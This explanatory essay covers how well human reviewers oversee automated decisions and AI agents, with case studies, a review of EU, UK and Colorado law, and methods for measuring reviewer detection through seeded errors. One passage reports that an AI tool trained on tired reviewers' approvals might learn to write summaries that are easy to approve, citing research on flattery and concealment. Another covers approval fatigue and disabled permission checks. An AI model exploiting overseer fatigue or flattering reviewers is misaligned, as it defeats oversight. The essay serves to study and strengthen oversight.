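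In 72 seconds a reviewer can read the tool's summary, but probably can't also open the photographs and telephone the district engineer, so a shortage of time also limits access to independent information. Overrides make the shortage worse. If the reviewer rejects 16 of the 400 recommendations and needs 15 extra minutes to document each rejection, the documentation takes four hours and leaves only 36 seconds to review each case, which gives a reviewer who is behind schedule a reason to approve.

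The alternative is to give six minutes each to 80 recommendations and none to the other 320. Suppose 20 of the 400 are wrong and a warning signal places 14 among the 80, the same proportions as in the earlier example of selective review. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors they see would find 5.6 a day on average. To do as well by skimming all 400 for 72 seconds each, the reviewer would have to catch 28% of the errors. The department can plant errors to test whether reviewers can reach that rate.

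### Cigna's batch denials

Very short reviews at the health insurer Cigna are unusually well documented, though its system wasn't modern AI. The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those Cigna accepted as a reason for the test or treatment. If it was, the software paid the claim. Otherwise the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial.

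In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in ten seconds. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

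Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials alone suggests there was little time for each one. One medical director's scorecard showed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had about 9.5 seconds per denial. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about these counts.

More time might have made little difference, because former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a lawsuit filed, Cigna said the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared most of this information, so a doctor who read it carefully would usually have reached the same answer, whether or not the patient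 needed the test.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician, shows what the missing records could contain. Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case is not enough to establish how often PxDx was wrong, and neither are appeals, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

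Cigna also had a financial reason to keep the process fast. In 2014 it added a test of the nervous system to the list, after its staff estimated that doing so would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. The company says that such savings go to its clients and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Even so, a doctor who is scored on the number of cases cleared gets no credit for stopping to request a record.

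Cigna replied publicly that PxDx is simple sorting technology without algorithms, AI or machine learning, that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients who use doctors in Cigna's network face no extra cost. Cigna also says a physician reviews mismatched claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. These points limit the likely harm, but they don't establish how long a doctor spent on each claim. In the 2025 court report, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another.

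Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition could go forward. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by October 29 to represent a wider class of patients, with Cigna's answer due in January 2027. As of that filing, the court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, but had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

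### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Staff at Polish job centres had a clear right to override the software's choice of profile but hardly used it. From 2014, the software sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview. GISWatch reports that each was scored from 0 to 8 and that the total decided the profile, so this too was a simple score and not modern AI. About two-thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which received the most resources. About a third were placed in the third profile, for which local offices had little to offer.

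The clerk could accept or change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jedrzej Niklas, cites early statistics in which clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. They mostly lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned it. The labour ministry had sent a mixed message, because it wanted staff to have the final say but also wanted offices to make more standardised decisions.

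The clerks' low override rate is unlikely to mean that the score was nearly always right. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

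The figure of 1 in 100 may also miss some disagreement. Clerks had to record what people told them by choosing from fixed options, such as a list of 22 obstacles to finding work. A clerk who disliked the likely result could choose a different option, and the software would record no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions were adjusted to what the unemployed person expected, while in many offices the computer effectively made the final decision.

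Offices with the same software therefore reviewed its results very differently. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people over-rely on automation. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as other influences on whether staff can oversee a system. Training individual clerks to be more sceptical would not change most of these.

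Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it more narrowly, because parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then abolished the scoring, which ended in 2019. Workload remains a problem in these offices. An OECD assessment reports that fewer staff work directly with clients and that those who remain have more administrative tasks.

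### Kentucky judges and pretrial risk scores

Judges have far more authority than job-centre clerks. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. This was another simple score, based on a checklist with points for each answer. Release without cash bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges could depart from it.

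Judges often overrode the default. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but raised the number of releases only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

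Frequent overrides show only that reviewers are free to disagree with a score. Override rates alone might have suggested that review was working well in Kentucky and badly in Poland. Some of the Kentucky overrides may have been sound responses to facts that the checklist left out, but the racial difference is a reason to doubt that all of them were. In 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, also a points score, which its courts were still using in the early 2020s.

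### Allegheny County's miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of whether reviewers notice wrong scores. Since 2016 the county has used a statistical model to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model is closer to a conventional regression than to a modern language model. It uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from the home, and shows the call screener a score from 1 to 20.

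For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

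The likely reason is that screeners had evidence the model didn't use, above all the caller's account of what had happened. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was low, the screener could see the mismatch. The study can't isolate that cause, and the screeners didn't catch every error. Still, the study is evidence from routine work that people can correct an automated score under the right conditions. The county was using a later version of the tool in 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether it disadvantaged families with disabilities.

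### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

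Most of the 97% were probably right, since most commands are harmless. Testing how well people review requires including a command they should reject. Anthropic had an outside firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Of these testers, 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who reached higher counts may also have been the ones who clicked through requests quickly.

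An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers rejected six that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share stopped by only about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users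 in the two groups may have been doing different work.

People also turn off the requests for permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation may believe its staff review every action when they have already turned off most of the checks.

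### When nobody can read everything

Even an attentive reviewer can't read all the work that agents now produce. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to convert Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervised the conversion of about 535,000 lines of code, which took 11 days.

Over 11 days, 535,000 lines of original code comes to nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need nearly 1,800 hours, or about 45 working weeks, to read it all. In 11 eight-hour days, the reviewer could read 26,400 lines, or about 5%.

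Automated tests can replace part of that reading. They suit conversions especially well because the old program supplies the expected answers. Software can run both versions on thousands of inputs, flag every difference in their output, and repeat the whole comparison after each change. Tests for a new feature are harder to write because someone first has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

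Tests still cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A program can pass them all and contain a security flaw, or be so badly organised that nobody can repair it later. A human reviewer can look for such problems in a random sample of the program's functions (self-contained pieces of code). If the reviewer reads 300 functions and finds no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the functions contain a fault they would have recognised. The sample doesn't protect against a rare, disastrous mistake, so the reviewer should also read every part that handles passwords, payments or the deletion of data.

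The road department has no older program that defines the right list of repairs, so someone still has to judge whether Mill Street matters more than Canal Street.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they use them, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of intermediate steps and judge the safety of each action, and current products do little to support this. Under the strain, people take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers may trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

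The second part of the argument is that people who hand work to an AI get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake, while beginners may never acquire it. This extends Bainbridge's old point about automation. For example, an official who has only approved the tool's lists of road repairs may not notice errors that a predecessor who ranked repairs by hand could have spotted.

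Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If the supplier of the road tool treated every approved repair as a correct answer, a tired reviewer's approvals would teach the tool to repeat its mistakes. It might also learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from research on flattery and concealment by AI systems, and do not demonstrate the full loop in a working product.

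The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, though a break might have helped. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows how fast a road official's judgement would decline. The distinction matters because reviewers can recover their attention by resting but need practice to maintain a skill.

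Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan that the user may not have followed. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning over months, which an experiment lasting a single session couldn't detect.

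Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, as saying that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones.

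Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, and logs record on whose behalf it acted. That person is responsible for the result even if they approved none of the steps. This gives people a reason to limit what their agents can do, but holding someone responsible doesn't restore a deleted database or recover money spent on the wrong road. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells agent services and benefits if customers stop waiting for human approval.

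### Selection, rotation and better tools

Brandwine's criticism applies to people who approve a stream of small actions, and is weaker against a checkpoint that pauses only for important decisions. Amazon's own guidance to AWS customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk operations and giving the reviewer enough context and a defined time to decide. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works this way, using automated checks for routine coding but personally reviewing work that affects other teams.

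Reviewing only selected recommendations can help attention as well as save time. In the example of 400 maintenance recommendations, a reviewer who reads them all meets an error about once in 20 cases. One who reads only the 80 selected meets an error about once in six, so checking is useful more often. Claude Code users reject 3% of single actions and 39% of plans, which fits this idea because a plan is a larger and rarer decision that people can understand as a whole. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% isn't evidence that they are catching errors.

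Other remedies reduce the flow of work. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes proposals for mandatory delays, limits on how many actions an agent may take in a given period, and approval by more than one person. It also suggests involving people at the design stage instead of only at approval. A limit can be based on reviewers' capacity. With eight reviewer-hours a day and six minutes per case, the department can review 80 high-risk recommendations a day, and the tool should hold any others until the next day. That delay is acceptable for resurfacing but not for a collapsed drain, so urgent cases need a separate reviewer.

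Better displays can help too, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they are enough, since a tired person may not read a clearer explanation either. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. A department can estimate how much working without AI would reduce the number of cases reviewed. Suppose a reviewer who normally handles 80 cases a day, at six minutes each, assesses four without the tool, at 20 minutes each. Those four take 80 minutes, which leaves 400 minutes for 66 ordinary reviews, so the day's total falls to 70. The four unaided assessments keep the reviewer in practice, and the department can compare them with the tool's recommendations afterwards.

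None of these measures gives reviewers the authority to reject a recommendation. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. The works department could have the reviewer report to the finance office instead of to the manager whose crews are waiting for the list. It could also stop counting cleared cases in reviewers' appraisals and have a supervisor discuss a few approvals each week along with the overrides, so that reviewers have to explain some approvals too.

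## What makes a review count in law, and how to measure it

Several laws now distinguish real human review from nominal review, and an organisation's duties can depend on which kind it runs. An organisation may therefore have to prove that it gives its reviewers time, authority and independence.

These laws mostly concern decisions about individual people, such as job applicants and borrowers. A tool that ranks roads probably falls outside all of them, though they could apply if the same city used AI to choose whom to hire for its road crews. The table compares four: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the UK's data protection law as amended in 2025, and a 2026 Colorado law and the rules its attorney general adopted in November.

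| Law | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the organisation must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All the relevant data | Change the decision | How far a person was involved, and at what stage |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the danger of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Documents on the oversight measures, and the system's logs |
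| UK law and guidance | Enough to challenge the AI's decision | Override it, and influence senior managers | A test plan with results, and a log of overrides with reasons |
| Colorado | The output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Approve, modify or override the decision | What else the person examined, and that they had the time, authority and expertise |

None of the four requires a reviewer to run a what-if simulation or compare a project with past ones. Testing for disparities is the closest to compulsory. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, and the UK regulator expects organisations to write down how reviewers will test a system for accuracy and bias. Colorado's new act, by contrast, drops earlier duties to assess a system's impact, keep a risk management policy and report known risks of discrimination,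 according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

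Whether the article applies therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee sign every output, because a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

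The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by leaving the formal decision to another company. But it sets no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. If a bank's decisions match the score 95% of the time, its loan officers may be copying the score, or they may be studying each application and usually reaching the same conclusion.

### The AI Act's oversight rules

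Article 14 requires those who build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

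The act is unusual in naming automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of. Awareness alone may do little. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment followed a biased AI even after a warning, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse when given flawed advice, despite 20 hours of training. A provider could meet this requirement with a good manual without much reducing the number of wrong decisions.

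Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which took effect a week earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists tools for employment, education and credit assessment among those affected. The act as a whole takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

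Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effective oversight. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection is harder, and the hardest is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either would alone. Article 14's stop button supports handover, and its power to override supports error detection. Article 14 does not require synergy, so a reviewer whose overrides are mostly wrong could still comply.

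### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The act also allows organisations to automate more decisions, if people can get an explanation, make their case, get human intervention and contest the result.

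In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to write reviewers' independence into job descriptions and reporting lines. It also expects the test plan to state the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. An organisation may be able to comply with the law without following these expectations.

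The ICO also treats reviewers as a possible source of error. It wants organisations to stop bad overrides from corrupting the AI's later decisions, and to be able to reopen a batch of cases if one reviewer turns out to have made serious mistakes. A road department whose supplier retrains the tool on approved lists would need both protections.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has the most demanding approach to proof. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers AI that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and public benefits. To meet that test, the AI's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

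*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that, under the rules adopted on November 19, an employer that looks at a candidate's score before or while deciding is presumed to have been influenced by it. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the scores. The presumption applies, but records of the review can probably rebut it. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list has no such evidence.

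In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to an October draft that applied the presumption when the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this wording confused correlation with causation and would apply the presumption even when a trained reviewer had reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds. The point about agreement is sound, but the adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, so agreement no longer seems to trigger the presumption. A careful reviewer still has to produce evidence.

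One reason to put that burden on the employer is that it controls the records. Reviewers' own accounts also don't reliably show what influenced them, since few of the analysts in the Anthropic trial mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. An employer could gather better evidence by having managers record a ranking before they open the scores.

One item on the list of evidence, decisions that went against the tool's output, could backfire because it rewards an employer for having some on file, whether or not the overrides were right. If the tool is rarely wrong, a manager who feels obliged to sometimes disagree will mostly replace good recommendations with worse ones.

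If the employer can't rebut the presumption, it must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the tool played. The candidate can then ask for a "meaningful human review", which the employer must finish within 45 days. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in this review. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to override, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only the first two. The review comes after the decision, so it is an appeal rather than a check before action, and the employer must offer it only where that is commercially reasonable.

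The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In early December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and a court hearing a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

California's rules, which start on the same day, cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company whose reviewers meet this test can avoid California's duties, just as a Colorado employer can avoid that state's duties by rebutting the presumption. Both states reward organisations for documenting a good review,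 so it is important to know what such documents can prove.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The EDPS warns that its May 2026 checklist is not a formal test of compliance. The checklist's first part applies to any system whose recommendations affect people. The second part applies where staff have the power to intervene, and adds conditions such as rest periods after demanding decisions and a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

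Several items go beyond what the laws in the table require. At least two people should independently oversee decisions with serious effects, and the organisation needs a procedure for resolving disagreements between them, or between a person and a system that reports high confidence. It should periodically test how well staff perform without the AI, and reconsider the whole oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, because earlier training may no longer fit.

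Some of the other items have weaker support. The checklist recommends showing confidence scores and plain-language explanations, but in several experiments the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which errors people could correct, and explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong advice. It also recommends hiding sensitive data the reviewer doesn't strictly need. That may keep a reviewer's prejudice out of a single case, but someone still needs the group data to test the whole batch for disparities. The road department could give that testing to the finance office.

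The EDPS also holds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. The earlier arithmetic supports this, because review still left 136 wrong decisions when the tool was wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases. Repairing the tool could remove far more errors than review did.

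The number of overrides is an unreliable guide to how much human intervention a system needs. Suppose a tool makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 80 of them but also wrongly overrides 16 correct recommendations. That reviewer makes 96 overrides and leaves 136 errors. A less attentive reviewer who caught only 10% of the errors, with the same 16 mistaken overrides, would make 36, and the same tool would look much closer to ready. An organisation that judges a system by how often people override it can therefore mistake weak review for a reliable tool. Whether to use the tool also depends on how well officials do without it. If they would be wrong 30% of the time working alone, a tool with 136 errors per 1,000 after review may be worth using while engineers improve it.

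### What a record leaves out

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) asks what a hospital could prove six months after a doctor overrode a confident AI recommendation. Many organisations could show that the override happened, but fewer could show what was on the doctor's screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether the doctor could still have changed the outcome. Replying to the post, Royce Priem points out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the override, so nobody can reconstruct them unless the system saved them.

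The road department could save the list as the reviewer saw it, the tool's version, the files the reviewer opened and when the crews became committed. These records would show if a reviewer never opened a photograph, but not whether a reviewer who opened it noticed the crack. A signature and a time stamp record who approved the list and when. Written reasons add less evidence than they seem to, because the analysts in the Anthropic trial often repeated the agent's arguments as their own.

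Agreement rates have a different problem. Let p again be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Then:

agreement rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different reviews can produce the same result. In each row below, the reviewer agrees with 990 of 1,000 recommendations.

| Situation | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct recommendations wrongly changed | Wrong decisions after review |
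|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI, excellent reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent AI, poor reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak AI, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A manager who sees only the 99% figure can't tell these apart. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users was uninformative in the same way until Anthropic tested how people responded to dangerous commands.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that the organisation has to validate along with the rest of the workflow. The organisation first rates the risk as if nobody were reviewing, and only then considers how much review reduces it. Burugupalli and colleagues, many of whom work for drug and technology companies, developed the framework from 113 documents and 18 interviews. They found that existing standards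 expect human oversight but don't specify how to show that a system using several tools stayed within its limits.

### Planting errors to measure detection

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to plant errors among the real recommendations and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The EDPS suggests measuring both the accuracy and speed of the reviewer's response.

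The road department could take a repair from an old list and delete the drain work from its forecast, or replace a damaged road among the 60 with a sound one. It should also move a dangerous road into the 140, because a test with only bad picks can't measure omission errors. Someone other than the reviewer should choose the seeded errors and decide beforehand what counts as catching one. Rejecting the altered forecast because the street name looks unfamiliar shouldn't count, since the reviewer hasn't noticed the missing drain work.

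If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. A reviewer with a true rate of 51% would catch 15 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would catch 15 or fewer about as rarely. About 70 seeded errors would narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the reviewer caught 180 of 240, the interval would be about 69% to 80%.

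Even the wide interval can be enough to show whether a reviewer reduces errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer with a detection rate of 51% reduces total errors if the false override rate is below about 2.7%. At a detection rate of 91%, the limit is about 4.8%. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct recommendations therefore reduces errors at any detection rate in the interval. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limits fall to about 0.5% and 0.9%, and the same reviewer adds errors at any detection rate in the interval.

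A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 seeded errors, so the detection rate means little without the false override rate, which is how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. The seeded errors can't be used to measure that rate.

### Second reviews and the fate of overrides

To find real errors that got through, the department can have a second person re-examine a random sample of approvals. This review should be blind, meaning that the second person doesn't know what the first decided and, if possible, hasn't seen the AI's recommendation. Otherwise they may anchor on the same answer. The EDPS suggests sampling perhaps 10% of decision logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, which for the road department means sampling rejected requests too.

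The earlier reviewer made 39 overrides in 1,000 cases and approved the other 961. If a second reviewer checked 192 of those approvals, about a fifth, and found six wrong, that would suggest about 30 wrong approvals in all. If follow-up also showed that 20 of the overrides were right, the first reviewer would have caught 20 of about 50 errors, a detection rate of 40%. Because the sample contains only six wrong approvals, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to about 60, which puts the detection rate between roughly 25% and 60%.

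This calculation assumes the second reviewer is always right. If both reviewers judge the same cases independently, the overlap in their findings can instead be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors in 200 cases and the second finds 10, six of which the first also found. This suggests that the first reviewer detects 60% of errors, and that there are about 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. That estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as when shared records hid the cost of traffic diversions. A second reviewer who visits the road is more likely to catch such errors than one who reads the same file.

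Overrides need checking as well, because review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 20 of 39 (51%) were right, with an interval of about 35% to 68%, so the department can't yet tell whether its reviewer is helping. If the true share were 60%, the department would need somewhat more than 100 overrides to be reasonably sure that the share was above half.

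An override is hard to follow up when it prevents the action. If the reviewer drops Mill Street from the list, nobody learns what the repair would have cost. Engineers would have to inspect both the dropped road and the one that replaced it, without knowing which the tool had picked. They should also judge the override by what the reviewer could have known at the time, because an unrepaired road may survive a mild winter through luck.

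### Objections to seeded errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted forecasts. If these all end in three zeros, a reviewer can catch every one and still miss real errors, and the measured detection rate will be too high. The department can reduce this problem by copying mistakes the tool has made and by varying who writes the planted forecasts. It can also compare the measured rate with the detection rate for real errors estimated from the blind second review. If a reviewer catches 75% of the planted forecasts but an estimated 40% of real errors, the planted forecasts are too easy to spot.

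Planted errors may differ from real ones even when reviewers can't tell they were planted, because people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. The most dangerous real errors may come from a gap in the records that nobody has noticed. The department should therefore report the result as a detection rate for particular kinds of error, such as missing drain work, and it needs site visits to look for other kinds.

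Seeds also make errors more common. If 1,000 recommendations contain 10 real errors, adding 20 seeds triples the number, and people tend to search harder when errors are more common. The measured rate may then overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day, or reviewers may become suspicious and start rejecting sound recommendations. Planting two seeds a month keeps the change small, though it takes ten months to collect 20. The department can compare the override rate on real cases before and after seeding starts.

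The most serious objection is that someone might act on a test case. A crew could dig up a sound road, or a dangerous one could wait because the test had moved it off the list. The EDPS accepts such tests only where they won't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. This is easier to guarantee at a checkpoint than in live monitoring, because nothing happens until the hold ends. The department can keep the true list separately, restore it automatically once the reviewer has decided, and block the release of any list that still contains a test case. If a system can't guarantee that, the exercise should use a copy of the list after the real decision, though this makes the test less realistic.

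The ICO also suggests, as an option, giving reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This tests whether a reviewer keeps to a sound objection under pressure, which the analysts in the Anthropic trial often failed to do. It carries more risk, because the reviewer may abandon a correct judgement about a real case, so the department should run it only on seeded or closed cases.

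Reviewers may resent being deceived. Telling them that tests take place, without saying which cases are tests, removes part of the deception. Managers may also be tempted to rank reviewers by their scores, which is a mistake with numbers this small. If one reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeds and another catches 12, chance would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good reviewers about 40% of the time. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a search for causes instead of a scapegoat. A missed seed may well have a cause such as a photograph that takes a minute to load when the reviewer has 72 seconds.
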